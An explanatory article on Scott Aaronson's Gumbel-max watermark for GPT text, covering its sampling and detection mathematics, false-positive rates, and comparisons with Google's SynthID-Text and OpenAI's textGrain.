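# Scott Aaronson's watermark for GPT text and his case for deploying it

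## What the watermark is for and what it has to do

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices, too faint for a reader to notice, that lets someone with a secret number check whether a passage came from that model. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, devised one of the first such schemes in autumn 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, the company behind GPT and ChatGPT. OpenAI built a prototype but did not release it. Google DeepMind later put a closely related scheme, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a variant of it. OpenAI followed in October 2026 with its own text watermark, which *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

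### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text as a string of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Aaronson said in his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that GPT had about 100,000 different tokens. The neural network takes the string so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its only output is this list of probabilities, called the next-token distribution. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) therefore defines a language model as a function from strings of tokens to probability distributions over tokens. Ordinary software on the company's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and feeds the longer string back to the network. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

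Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A model would almost never continue it with "sugary", but "grey" and "overcast" both fit well, and the software uses a random number to choose between them. In other sentences, only one next word is likely. Aaronson told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in a 2023 interview that GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent after "The ball rolls down the". The software still makes a random draw there, but the result is almost always "hill".

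Operators can adjust how random the choice of each token is with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Aaronson's scheme works by controlling the random choice, so it needs a temperature above zero.

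Entropy measures how much real choice a next-token distribution leaves. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the possible tokens, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Two equally likely tokens give one bit of entropy, and four give two bits. A 99–1 split gives only about 0.08 bits, and certainty gives zero. If each of 300 tokens carries one bit on average, the model could have produced something like 2³⁰⁰ different passages (about 10⁹⁰), all roughly equally likely. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post of August 2026, Aaronson calls this "a cloud of exponentially many possibilities", and a watermark influences which of them the model produces. His example of the opposite case is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, which leaves almost nothing for a watermark to influence, except perhaps the spacing.

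The computer usually makes this draw with random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. In slides by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), the weather sentence always continues with "overcast" under seed 42 and with "grey" under seed 99. A watermark in Aaronson's style replaces the arbitrary seed with something the company can reconstruct. A pseudorandom function combines a secret number, called the key, with the context, meaning the few tokens just before the next one. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recompute them.

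Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Nobody at the table would notice a difference, but someone who knew pi and had a list of the moves could spot the match afterwards. Unlike pi, a watermark key normally stays secret, because anyone who had it could keep rewriting a text until the match disappeared.

### How Aaronson came to the problem

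Aaronson announced his leave in June 2022, in a blog post titled *OpenAI!*. Blog readers had asked what it would take for him to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He had answered that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to solve. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. The job was to think about what computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are to compute, could contribute to AI safety. It was supposed to last one year but lasted two. The announcement listed three possible projects, none of which was a watermark.

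Aaronson had the idea that summer, partly because dedicated trolls were impersonating people on his blog and he realised that GPT would make this much easier. By the November lecture, watermarking was his main project, and the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype that seemed to get a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the lecture, and newspapers and magazines began asking how anyone would recognise a machine-written essay. Aaronson joked to Filan that he had seen this coming about three months ahead.

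OpenAI's leadership decided against deploying the watermark, and the paper about it never appeared. Aaronson promised details soon in the lecture, and his slides of May 2023, *Reform AI Alignment*, still list a "paper in preparation". In August 2026 he said that the field had already absorbed the scheme and moved beyond it by the time he sat down to write, and he admitted that he had shirked his duty. The first-hand sources for this widely cited scheme are therefore talks, slides, blog posts and an interview, and the full mathematics is written out only in other people's papers.

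### What the mark should expose

Aaronson wanted the watermark to make three kinds of deception harder. Students could hand in GPT's essays as their own work. Propagandists could spam every blog with plausible, on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, without employing a building full of people to write them. And someone could imitate another person's writing style to incriminate them.

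Aaronson found that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. A bought essay, for example, is no use to a student once the teacher knows where it came from, and a thousand supportive comments no longer persuade readers who know that one program wrote them all. He concluded that a watermark would work against most misuses at once.

The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making advice, or for a security hole in a piece of software, never has to publish the answer, so they have no reason to care whether anybody can trace it. Aaronson told Filan that AI developers need to solve both problems, but a watermark doesn't help with either. In his slides, he put a question mark after "most". The claim is much more convincing for text whose readers would treat it differently if they knew its source, though somebody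 still has to run the check.

Some of his colleagues in AI alignment are unimpressed for another reason. They worry about a superintelligence wiping out humanity, and term papers seem beside the point. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the deep and general question of whether, and in what senses, one can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs always remain recognisable as coming from that AI. He had earlier defended work on near-term problems to Filan by comparing it with partial progress on P versus NP, an open question about the limits of efficient computation. Researchers have solved problems that probably had to be solved before anyone could answer that question, but nobody can say how much work is left.

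Aaronson's 2022 scheme watermarks only text generated on a company's server, because it is a wrapper around the neural network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the network could run it without the wrapper and get unmarked text. Aaronson described a harder, open problem to Filan, which is whether a developer could publish a model with a built-in watermark that nobody could remove without retraining the whole model.

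### Classifiers and databases

A company could also try to recognise its model's text with a classifier, an AI system that guesses from style whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. By early 2023 a Princeton undergraduate, Edward Tian, had released one called GPTZero, and OpenAI had released another. Aaronson thought them better than chance but very far from reliable. People were finding passages of Shakespeare, the Bible and the American Declaration of Independence that the classifiers attributed to a machine. He also had reason to expect detection to get harder, because developers train language models to continue a text the way a person would. Each better model's text should be harder for a given classifier to recognise, so the classifier's makers would have to keep improving it just to stay as accurate.

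That argument looks weaker now. By August 2026 Aaronson himself was sending colleagues who wanted to catch cheating students to Pangram, a classifier that CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes as popular among journalists. He called it "a first line of defense". A reader of his blog quoted an explanation of why such tools work. On this account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because their training only taught them to approximate the range of human writing. Developers have since trained their models to prefer some answers over others, and those preferences show up in the prose. Anthropic, for example, mentions an overuse of the word "quietly". If this is right, the problem is Aaronson's premise, because developers now train chatbots to do more than predict what a human would write.

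Pangram's reliability is harder to judge. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle tested it on 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's launch, and it rated them all human-written. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 278 tries is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent, and these were all one teacher's students. Another reader of Aaronson's blog complained that Pangram had divided a children's book by the reader's wife into human and machine passages with no pattern the reader could see. One can only estimate a classifier's error rate from samples of writing, and the rate may be different for other kinds of writers. With a watermark, the company supplies the randomness itself, so it can in principle calculate the rate.

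OpenAI controls the server, so it could simply store everything GPT writes and look up suspicious text later. Aaronson's main objection is privacy. Even if the company answered only yes or no, a clever person could use the answers to learn what other people had been asking GPT to write. Filan suggested storing only a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of the text, as websites do with passwords. But people take one paragraph out of three or change a few words, and the fingerprint of the altered text no longer matches. To catch altered copies, the company would have to search for shared snippets, which brings back the privacy problem.

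In 2026 a reader of Aaronson's blog proposed hashing each output in small chunks. That would help with excerpts, though changing one word would still stop its chunk from matching. A database is also less useful for very probable text. GPT may well have produced a list of the first hundred primes at some point, but finding that list in the records wouldn't show where a particular copy came from.

Aaronson still thinks companies should log conversations for safety, so that there is a reliable record to consult if a crime leads back to GPT. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an independent study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) recommends watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots, with logs and classifiers as possible additions. The metadata is a label attached to the file, which the provider can sign to prevent forgery. But it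 works only in file formats that have a place for it, and it is easy to remove.

### What the design has to achieve

A watermark avoids these difficulties only if it meets some demanding conditions. Users must not be able to detect it. It therefore cannot rely on invisible characters or other additions to the text, which anyone who knew about them could delete, or on habits of phrasing that an attentive reader might notice. In Aaronson's design, a user could tell marked text from unmarked text only by breaking the pseudorandom function, which he did not expect anyone to do.

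The text must also be as good as it would have been without the watermark. Aaronson claimed that a watermark could be added with no loss of quality by leaving the model's word probabilities alone and changing only the source of the random numbers used to choose words. The more obvious method is to make certain combinations of words slightly more probable, but this alters the probabilities the developer wanted, and a stronger signal brings a greater risk of worse text.

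The detector has to work with only the tokens and the key. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain quantum computing, deletes the opening lines of the reply and posts the rest as their own. The probability of each word depended on everything before it, including the prompt and the deleted lines, so nobody who sees only the post can reconstruct the probabilities. When a reader raised this in 2026, Aaronson answered that it was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme had solved. Detection should also survive light editing, such as a few inserted or deleted words or some reordered sentences, although Aaronson conceded from the beginning that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat it.

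False positives, meaning unmarked texts that the detector reports as marked, have to be very rare, because a teacher who acts on one accuses an innocent student. If a university checks 10,000 honest essays, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means 100 such accusations, and even 0.1 percent means 10. Making the rate low enough requires a lot of text, since each token adds only a little evidence and a token with no entropy adds none.

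## Putting the watermark into the text

Aaronson's scheme replaces one step of text generation, the random draw. Once the next-token distribution is ready and adjusted for temperature, the software does the following:

1. It takes the probability pᵢ of each candidate token i.
2. It feeds the key, the context and the candidate into the pseudorandom function, which returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1.
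3. It computes rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) for every candidate and writes the token with the largest result.

The software adds the new token to the context, drops the oldest one, and starts again. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson explained only the case in which several tokens are equally probable. The exponents are then equal, so the software picks the token with the largest r. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper about a scheme derived from Aaronson's, gives the general rule.

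The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely tokens most. Every r is below one, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, and a token with probability 0.1 has its r raised to the tenth power. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1, and that the pseudorandom function returns 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70 for them, respectively.

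| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| damp | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.028 |

The software writes "overcast", although "grey" was twice as likely. To be chosen instead, "grey" would have needed an r above 0.64, and "damp" an r above 0.93.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

This rule picks "grey" 60 percent of the time, and the proof is short. Treat each rᵢ as a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let Eᵢ = −ln rᵢ. The chance that Eᵢ exceeds t is the chance that rᵢ is below e^(−t), which is e^(−t). So Eᵢ follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The time a radioactive atom takes to decay also follows an exponential distribution.

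Dividing Eᵢ by the token's probability gives Eᵢ/pᵢ, which exceeds t with probability e^(−pᵢt). It therefore behaves like the time at which an alarm clock rings, if the clock goes off at random at rate pᵢ. Clocks for more likely tokens tend to ring sooner. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) has the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ, so the software writes the token whose clock rings first. In the example, the clocks ring at 1.16, 0.74 and 3.57.

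For token i to win at time t, its own clock has to ring then, which has probability density pᵢe^(−pᵢt), and every other clock has to be silent still, which has probability e^(−pⱼt) for each other token j. All the probabilities add up to one, so the product of these terms is just pᵢe^(−t). Summing over all possible times gives

∫₀^∞ pᵢe^(−t) dt = pᵢ

which is the probability the model assigned in the first place.

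The race also creates the watermark, because it favors tokens with high r. Whichever token wins, the winning time T is exponential with mean 1, and the winner's r equals e^(−pᵢT), which averages 1/(1 + pᵢ). A winner with probability 0.1 therefore has an average r of about 0.91, and one with probability 0.6 has an average of about 0.63. A token that was certain to be chosen averages 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so it carries no signal. The detector later recomputes each token's r and combines the values into a score.

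The proof assumed truly random numbers, but the scheme uses pseudorandom ones. The exact requirement, given in *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang, 2026), is that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart with more than a tiny advantage. Keeping that advantage to at most 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, requires a key of at least 128 bits, because an attacker could do better by guessing a shorter one.

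### How much context to use

In his lecture, Aaronson says only that the sequences of tokens should be short. Their length is a compromise, because a context can be too short or too long.

With a context of one token, the pseudorandom function returns the same numbers after every "the", so the key favours the same few nouns there throughout the text and in every other text the model writes. Longer contexts repeat less often, but they still repeat. Sander and colleagues give the examples of code and long reasoning traces, which contain many repeated phrases.

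A longer context makes the watermark more fragile. If somebody replaces a token, the detector computes the wrong r for that token and for every later token whose context includes it. With a context of four, one replaced token spoils up to five values of r. A token keeps its signal only if it and its whole context are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, that holds for 56 percent of tokens with a context of one, 24 percent with a context of four and 4 percent with a context of ten.

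### What "no loss of quality" means

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The proof above shows this for one token in a new context. However, companies use one key, at least for a while, rather than averaging over all of them.

With that key, the numbers in the weather example never change, so the software writes "overcast" every time the same context comes up with the same probabilities, even though the word should appear only 30 percent of the time. Over a long text, such chance effects of the key even out if the contexts are new, because each one brings new numbers, but they don't if contexts repeat. Sander and colleagues therefore distinguish schemes that preserve only the probability of each token from those that also preserve the probability of a whole answer. The plain Gumbel-max watermark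 is the first kind.

The effect is clearest when somebody sends the same prompt twice. The first context is the same, so the first token is the same, which makes the second context the same, and so on to the end. Someone who asks for a baby name twenty times can get the same name every time. Users can therefore notice the watermark by repeating a prompt, which limits Aaronson's claim that they could notice it only by breaking the pseudorandom function.

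*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) criticised the scheme for biasing the model's output in this way. Aaronson acknowledges that the watermark favours certain short sequences of tokens over others. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) explains that the Stanford design takes its random numbers in order from a long fixed list, which serves as the key, regardless of the preceding tokens. A repeated phrase therefore gets different numbers the second time. The detector has to work out which part of the list matches a passage, and the guarantee against bias covers only a limited amount of text because the list eventually starts again.

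In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir went further with a watermark that is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. No efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even after sending as many prompts as it has time for and comparing the answers. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues stress that this is a stronger property than preserving the probability of each token.

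In their simplified version of the scheme, the model writes bits instead of words. If the probability of a 1 is p, the software takes a uniform random number u from the key and writes 1 when u is at most p. That gives each bit the right probability, but using the same numbers for every answer would bring back the repetition. To avoid this, the full scheme uses ordinary randomness for the beginning of each answer. Once the beginning contains enough entropy that it will almost certainly never occur again, the software feeds it into the pseudorandom function to watermark the rest.

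The opening block acts as a very long context, so changing a word in it prevents the detector from reconstructing the numbers that depend on that block. Aaronson calls the scheme a substantial improvement on his own, and it does offer better secrecy. But the weaker guarantee of a short context may be more useful to a teacher checking a lightly edited essay.

### Google's live test and John Gruber's objection

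For its 2024 *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind tested whether users notice watermarking. It served nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

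These results didn't persuade John Gruber, a technology writer best known for covering Apple. In his Daring Fireball post responding to Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), he argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a model should choose the best word every time. If it writes that its favourite tropical fruits are mango and bananas, it should be because bananas fit better than pineapple. With a watermark, he says, the choice may have depended on a secret key, so the text must be worse, if only slightly. He dismisses the thumbs data because, he says, nobody clicks thumbs-down over such a small difference in wording.

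Aaronson replied impolitely on his blog. He argued that the software was going to pick at random from many possible texts anyway, so there is no original document for the watermark to damage. A reader added that if the "best" word means the most probable one, Gruber should ask for temperature zero, which people generally think makes chatbots write worse.

Gruber describes the more obvious method, which Aaronson avoided. At every step, the key sorts words into a green and a red list, and the software makes the green ones more probable. If "grey" has a 60 percent chance and lands on the red list, its chance falls below 60 percent. Aaronson is right that his rule avoids this, because "grey" keeps its 60 percent chance when averaged across keys, and a key is as likely to favour good words as bad ones.

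The companies' own wording had made the mistake easy. Google wrote, in a public description that Gruber quotes, that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", and Anthropic used the word "nudge".

In a follow-up, Gruber accepted that a watermark might change only the source of the randomness, but still thought it very likely to harm the prose. He said that supporters would show examples if they had them. Examples couldn't settle the question, though, because the unmarked model could have written any marked passage too. Settling it requires comparing many texts, as Google did. Gruber's criticism has some force here, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of prose. They would reveal a watermark that made Gemini noticeably worse, but probably not one that made it repeat itself across conversations, since each user sees only a few answers. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking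 and quality loss*, observes that many people in the argument couldn't agree on how to measure quality.

### What SynthID-Text and textGrain changed

Both deployed designs keep Aaronson's basic idea of using a key and a context, but they deal with repetition by making part of each choice truly random.

SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. In its simplest form, the software draws two candidate tokens at random from the next-token distribution. The pseudorandom function gives each a number, the higher number wins, and a coin flip settles ties. If "grey" has a probability of 0.6, both candidates are "grey" with probability 0.36. Exactly one is "grey" with probability 0.48, and "grey" wins half of those matches when averaged over keys. Its overall probability of being chosen is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, the same as without the watermark. The full design starts with many candidates and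 plays several rounds, with new pseudorandom numbers in each. Every extra round strengthens the watermark and makes the choice of token less random.

The candidates are drawn at random, so the same context can produce different tokens. The SynthID-Text paper also introduced a way to handle repetition within an answer. When a context recurs, the software draws the next token in the ordinary way and leaves it unmarked. According to Sander and colleagues, this preserves the probabilities of the whole answer but slightly weakens the watermark signal.

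textGrain, OpenAI's design, sets a budget for the key's influence. At each step the key sorts the vocabulary into groups and picks one column of a table, which says how strongly to favour each group. Take the simplest case, with "grey" at 0.7 and "overcast" at 0.3, each in a group of its own. One column might make the split 90–10 and the other 50–50. The two columns come up equally often, so "grey" still averages 70 percent. In either case the software then makes a real random draw from the adjusted split. Here the key has removed about a sixth of the entropy, and the rest remains as variety between answers. OpenAI chooses what fraction to remove, and the software recalculates the table for every token to match.

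Meta's researchers compared the designs on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, at settings that gave equally varied answers. With either design, they detected 89 percent of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Both did worse with speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model replaces the drafts it rejects, and these replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments. When the researchers drew the last token of each batch with a separate key, detection fell to 50 percent for SynthID-Text and 67 percent for textGrain. OpenAI's method for this situation reached 84 percent but produced about 5 percent fewer tokens per batch. Meta had a reason to look for this weakness because it was presenting a rival watermark, but any scheme designed to draw one token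 at a time has the same problem.

textGrain also pays a price when people edit the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that some heavily edited texts are beyond any textGrain detector although the Gumbel-max watermark would still be detectable in them. Their result concerns how much text a detector needs as the signal gets weaker. If editing halves the share of tokens that still carry the mark, both watermarks need roughly four times as much text. But if the model's choices become half as uncertain, meaning that the probability left over for everything except the top token halves, Gumbel-max needs roughly twice as much text and textGrain four times.

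Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a good detector. With the detector Aaronson proposed, which adds up a score for each token, Gumbel-max has the same limit as textGrain.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table, not to retaining randomness. Adding columns would help but would require more computation for every token. Their randomised version of Gumbel-max leaves just as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't. The theorem describes very long texts and gives no detection rate for an ordinary essay. In OpenAI's own tests on 200-token passages, about 80 percent were detected before editing and 17 percent after someone changed a quarter of the words, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

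## Detecting the watermark and judging the result

The selection rule favours tokens with a high r, so a detector recomputes each token's r and checks whether the values are higher than chance would explain. Aaronson's detector splits the text into tokens and does the following:

1. It feeds the key, the context and the token into the pseudorandom function, which returns the token's r.
2. It computes ln(1/(1 − r)) and adds the result to a running total, the score.
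3. After the last token, it compares the score with a threshold and reports a watermark if the score is higher.

The logarithm gives the most weight to values of r close to one. A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, "overcast" in the weather example (r = 0.80) adds 1.61, and a token with r = 0.99 adds 4.61.

The detector doesn't need the prompt, because r depends only on the key and on tokens in the text. If somebody cuts a passage out of a longer answer, the detector can still score all but the first few tokens, whose context is missing. It doesn't need the model's probabilities either. They influenced which token was chosen, but in unmarked text r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model would have predicted, so the company can set the threshold without them.

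The score needs more text than a detector that knew the model's probabilities would. Such a detector could check whether each token was exactly the one the selection rule would produce. If the model had an even choice between two tokens at each step, its unmarked text would match the rule half the time, so fourteen matches in a row would happen by chance once in 16,384 cases. The score needs hundreds of tokens to reach similar odds.

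### What the score should be

Whoever writes an unmarked text chooses the words without knowing the key, so each r behaves like a uniform random number. Each term ln(1/(1 − r)) follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, like the Eᵢ in the proof of the selection rule. The total over n tokens follows a Gamma(n, 1) distribution, with mean n and standard deviation √n.

For marked text, suppose the model has k equally likely tokens. The software writes the one with the largest r, which also has the largest ln(1/(1 − r)). That term is the largest of k independent exponential numbers, so it behaves like the time until the last of k alarm clocks has rung. The first of the k clocks rings after 1/k on average, the next takes another 1/(k − 1), and the last one takes 1. Together they take

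H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is called the k-th harmonic number. Each of the k tokens has probability p = 1/k, so the average can also be written H(1/p), and an integral extends it to every other probability:

H(1/p) = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^(1/p)) / (1 − x) dx

A token that was certain to be chosen contributes 1 on average, just as in unmarked text. One of two equal choices contributes 1.5, and one of ten equal choices contributes 2.93. For very unlikely tokens, H(1/p) is close to ln(1/p) plus Euler's constant, which is about 0.577. Aaronson said in his 2022 lecture that this constant and π²/6 appeared in his proof, but he didn't explain why.

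The π²/6 comes from a lower bound that *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) credits to Aaronson and Kirchner. The expected score of a marked text exceeds n by at least (π²/6 − 1) times the text's total entropy, measured with natural logarithms, so each bit of entropy adds at least about 0.45 to the expected score.

### How much text is enough

If half the tokens in a marked 400-token passage were chosen from two equally likely options and the other half had only one possible option, the passage's expected score is 200 × 1.5 + 200 × 1 = 500. Unmarked text of the same length averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20, and it reaches 500 in about two cases in a million. For a 40-token passage with the same mix, marked text averages 50 and unmarked text averages 40, but unmarked text reaches 50 about 6 percent of the time. The marked average is 25 percent above the unmarked average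 at both lengths, but chance variation is proportionally larger in the shorter passage.

These averages make detection look slightly easier than it is, because about half of all marked passages score below their average. The table shows how many marked passages with the same mixture of even and forced choices would pass a threshold that unmarked text exceeds once in 10,000 cases.

| Tokens | Average score, unmarked | Average score, marked | Threshold | Marked passages detected |
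|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 68 | under 1% |
| 200 | 200 | 250 | 257 | about 32% |
| 400 | 400 | 500 | 479 | about 84% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 910 | about 99.9% |

Aaronson's 2022 estimate that detection takes a few hundred tokens is about right for text like this, although at 200 tokens the detector would miss two out of three passages.

Real text may offer more or less choice. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, recorded the probability of the most likely token at 4,997 steps of ChatGPT-3.5's writing. It was above 99 percent at about 30 percent of the steps and above 82 percent at 57 percent of them. Newer models may leave less choice. Sander and colleagues note that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning already have much lower entropy. The signal in Aaronson's detector grows in proportion to the number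 of tokens times their average entropy, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. If the average entropy halves, the detector needs about four times as much text.

### False positives

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector that checks a million human-written essays flags about 100 of them. How much a teacher should trust a flag also depends on how many of the essays are watermarked. If 50,000 watermarked 400-token essays are added to the million, the detector catches about 42,000 of them, and about one flag in 400 is false. If only 100 are added, it catches about 84, and more than half of the flags are false.

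The same caution applies to a claim that a detector is 99.9 percent confident. If the claim means a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector flags 1,000 of the million human essays. That rate doesn't mean that a flagged student has a 99.9 percent chance of having used the model.

The calculated false-positive rate assumes that the values of r are independent, which isn't true when a text repeats itself. A phrase that happened to score high would count again every time it appeared. Detectors can avoid this by counting each combination of context and token only once. Sander and colleagues checked their calculations on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, and the observed false-positive rate closely matched the predicted one down to about 1 in 10,000.

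The rate also shouldn't depend on how somebody writes. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) discusses earlier evidence that classifiers wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. That finding doesn't carry over directly to a watermark detector, which checks for traces of a key rather than style.

However, not every watermark detector has a calculable error rate. Google DeepMind proposed two detectors for SynthID-Text, one of which is a classifier trained on the scores of marked and unmarked texts. Sander and colleagues object that the classifier can't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, and they found that it became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their test isn't neutral, because their own watermark competes with SynthID-Text and they couldn't reproduce the classifier's published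 performance. But outsiders can't check the deployed detectors, because no company has published how it calibrates its own.

### Better ways to score

Aaronson's formula is only one way to turn high values of r into a score. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *The Annals of Statistics* in 2025, looked for the formula that misses the fewest marked texts as passages get longer. They assumed that the model's favourite token never has a probability above 1 − Δ, and then considered the hardest case that this allows. If Δ is below one half, that is a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ, and the best score for each token is

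ln(r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ))

This score is the logarithm of how much more common a given r is in marked text than in unmarked text. Unlike Aaronson's score, which has no upper limit, it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so one lucky token in a human's essay can't raise the total very much.

Li and colleagues tested the formulas on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. Their own formula missed the fewest watermarked texts, and Aaronson's missed the second fewest. But they allowed a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which is too high for a teacher to accept. Their formula also requires choosing a value for Δ.

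In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Tor Lattimore of Google DeepMind proposed a formula that doesn't require this choice. It adds up 1/√(1 − r), capping very large values. In low-entropy text, most of the evidence comes from a few unlikely tokens whose r is extremely close to one, and this formula gives them even more weight than Aaronson's does. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a small probability β, the amount of text needed grows roughly as 1/β, compared with the square of one over the entropy for Aaronson's score. Lattimore proved that hardly any detector without access to the model could do better. But in brief tests on real language, the new score did slightly worse than Aaronson's.

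Ignoring tokens that carry no evidence helps more. Leaving out the 200 forced tokens in the earlier example would reduce the average scores to 300 for marked text and 200 for unmarked text. The chance of unmarked text scoring as high as the marked average would fall from about two in a million to about one in three billion.

A detector has no record of which tokens were forced, but a small language model can estimate this from the text. Sander and colleagues used this method with their own variant of the Gumbel-max watermark on text from the open model Qwen3.5-27B. For the median answer, the probability of getting such a high score by chance fell from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. Using the full 27-billion-parameter model for the estimates reduced it to about 1 in 160 million, but required far more memory.

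Unmarked passages in a longer document dilute the evidence in the same way. If somebody pastes the 400-token passage into a report of 4,000 tokens, the expected score is 4,100, which an entirely human report would reach about 6 percent of the time. Aaronson suggested in 2022 that one could work out which parts of a long text came from GPT. Sander and colleagues do this by searching many overlapping sections of the document and raising the standard of proof to allow for the number of searches. They could still find 400 marked tokens in one block among 12,000, but not 400 split into five pieces in an 8,000-token document.

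*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) develops methods for estimating how much of a text is watermarked, with versions for Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text. For a teacher, that estimate is often more useful than knowing whether an essay contains any watermarked text.

### Computer code

Better scoring can't help where the model has only one plausible next token. When a reader asked whether code leaves enough room for a watermark, Aaronson answered that most code "should have plenty of entropy". A programmer can choose variable names and spacing, write a+b or b+a, and solve a small problem in several ways. The reader wasn't convinced, because language models copy the conventions of the code they are working on and many projects use software that standardises spacing.

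Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, using the settings that are supposed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it but with the same random seed, and once without it and with a different seed, to show how much answers vary without a watermark. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

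| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: AI judge's preference for marked text | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code passing its tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code passing its tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Marked prose outscores unmarked prose | 78% | 82% |
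| Marked code outscores unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. The detection rates are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. The last two rows give the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 50 percent would be no better than guessing.

The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did. The code results are less clear. Llama's code did 3.1 percentage points worse with the watermark, and the margin of error extended slightly beyond five points, the largest difference the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent. One unlucky key might explain the drop. Sander and colleagues lost one or two points on code with their own watermark, which was within the range they got by changing keys and seeds.

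Detection on code was barely better than guessing. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also very short, and fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. The experiment supports the sceptical reader for short exercises like these, but it didn't test programs of several thousand lines, and Aaronson could still be right about those.

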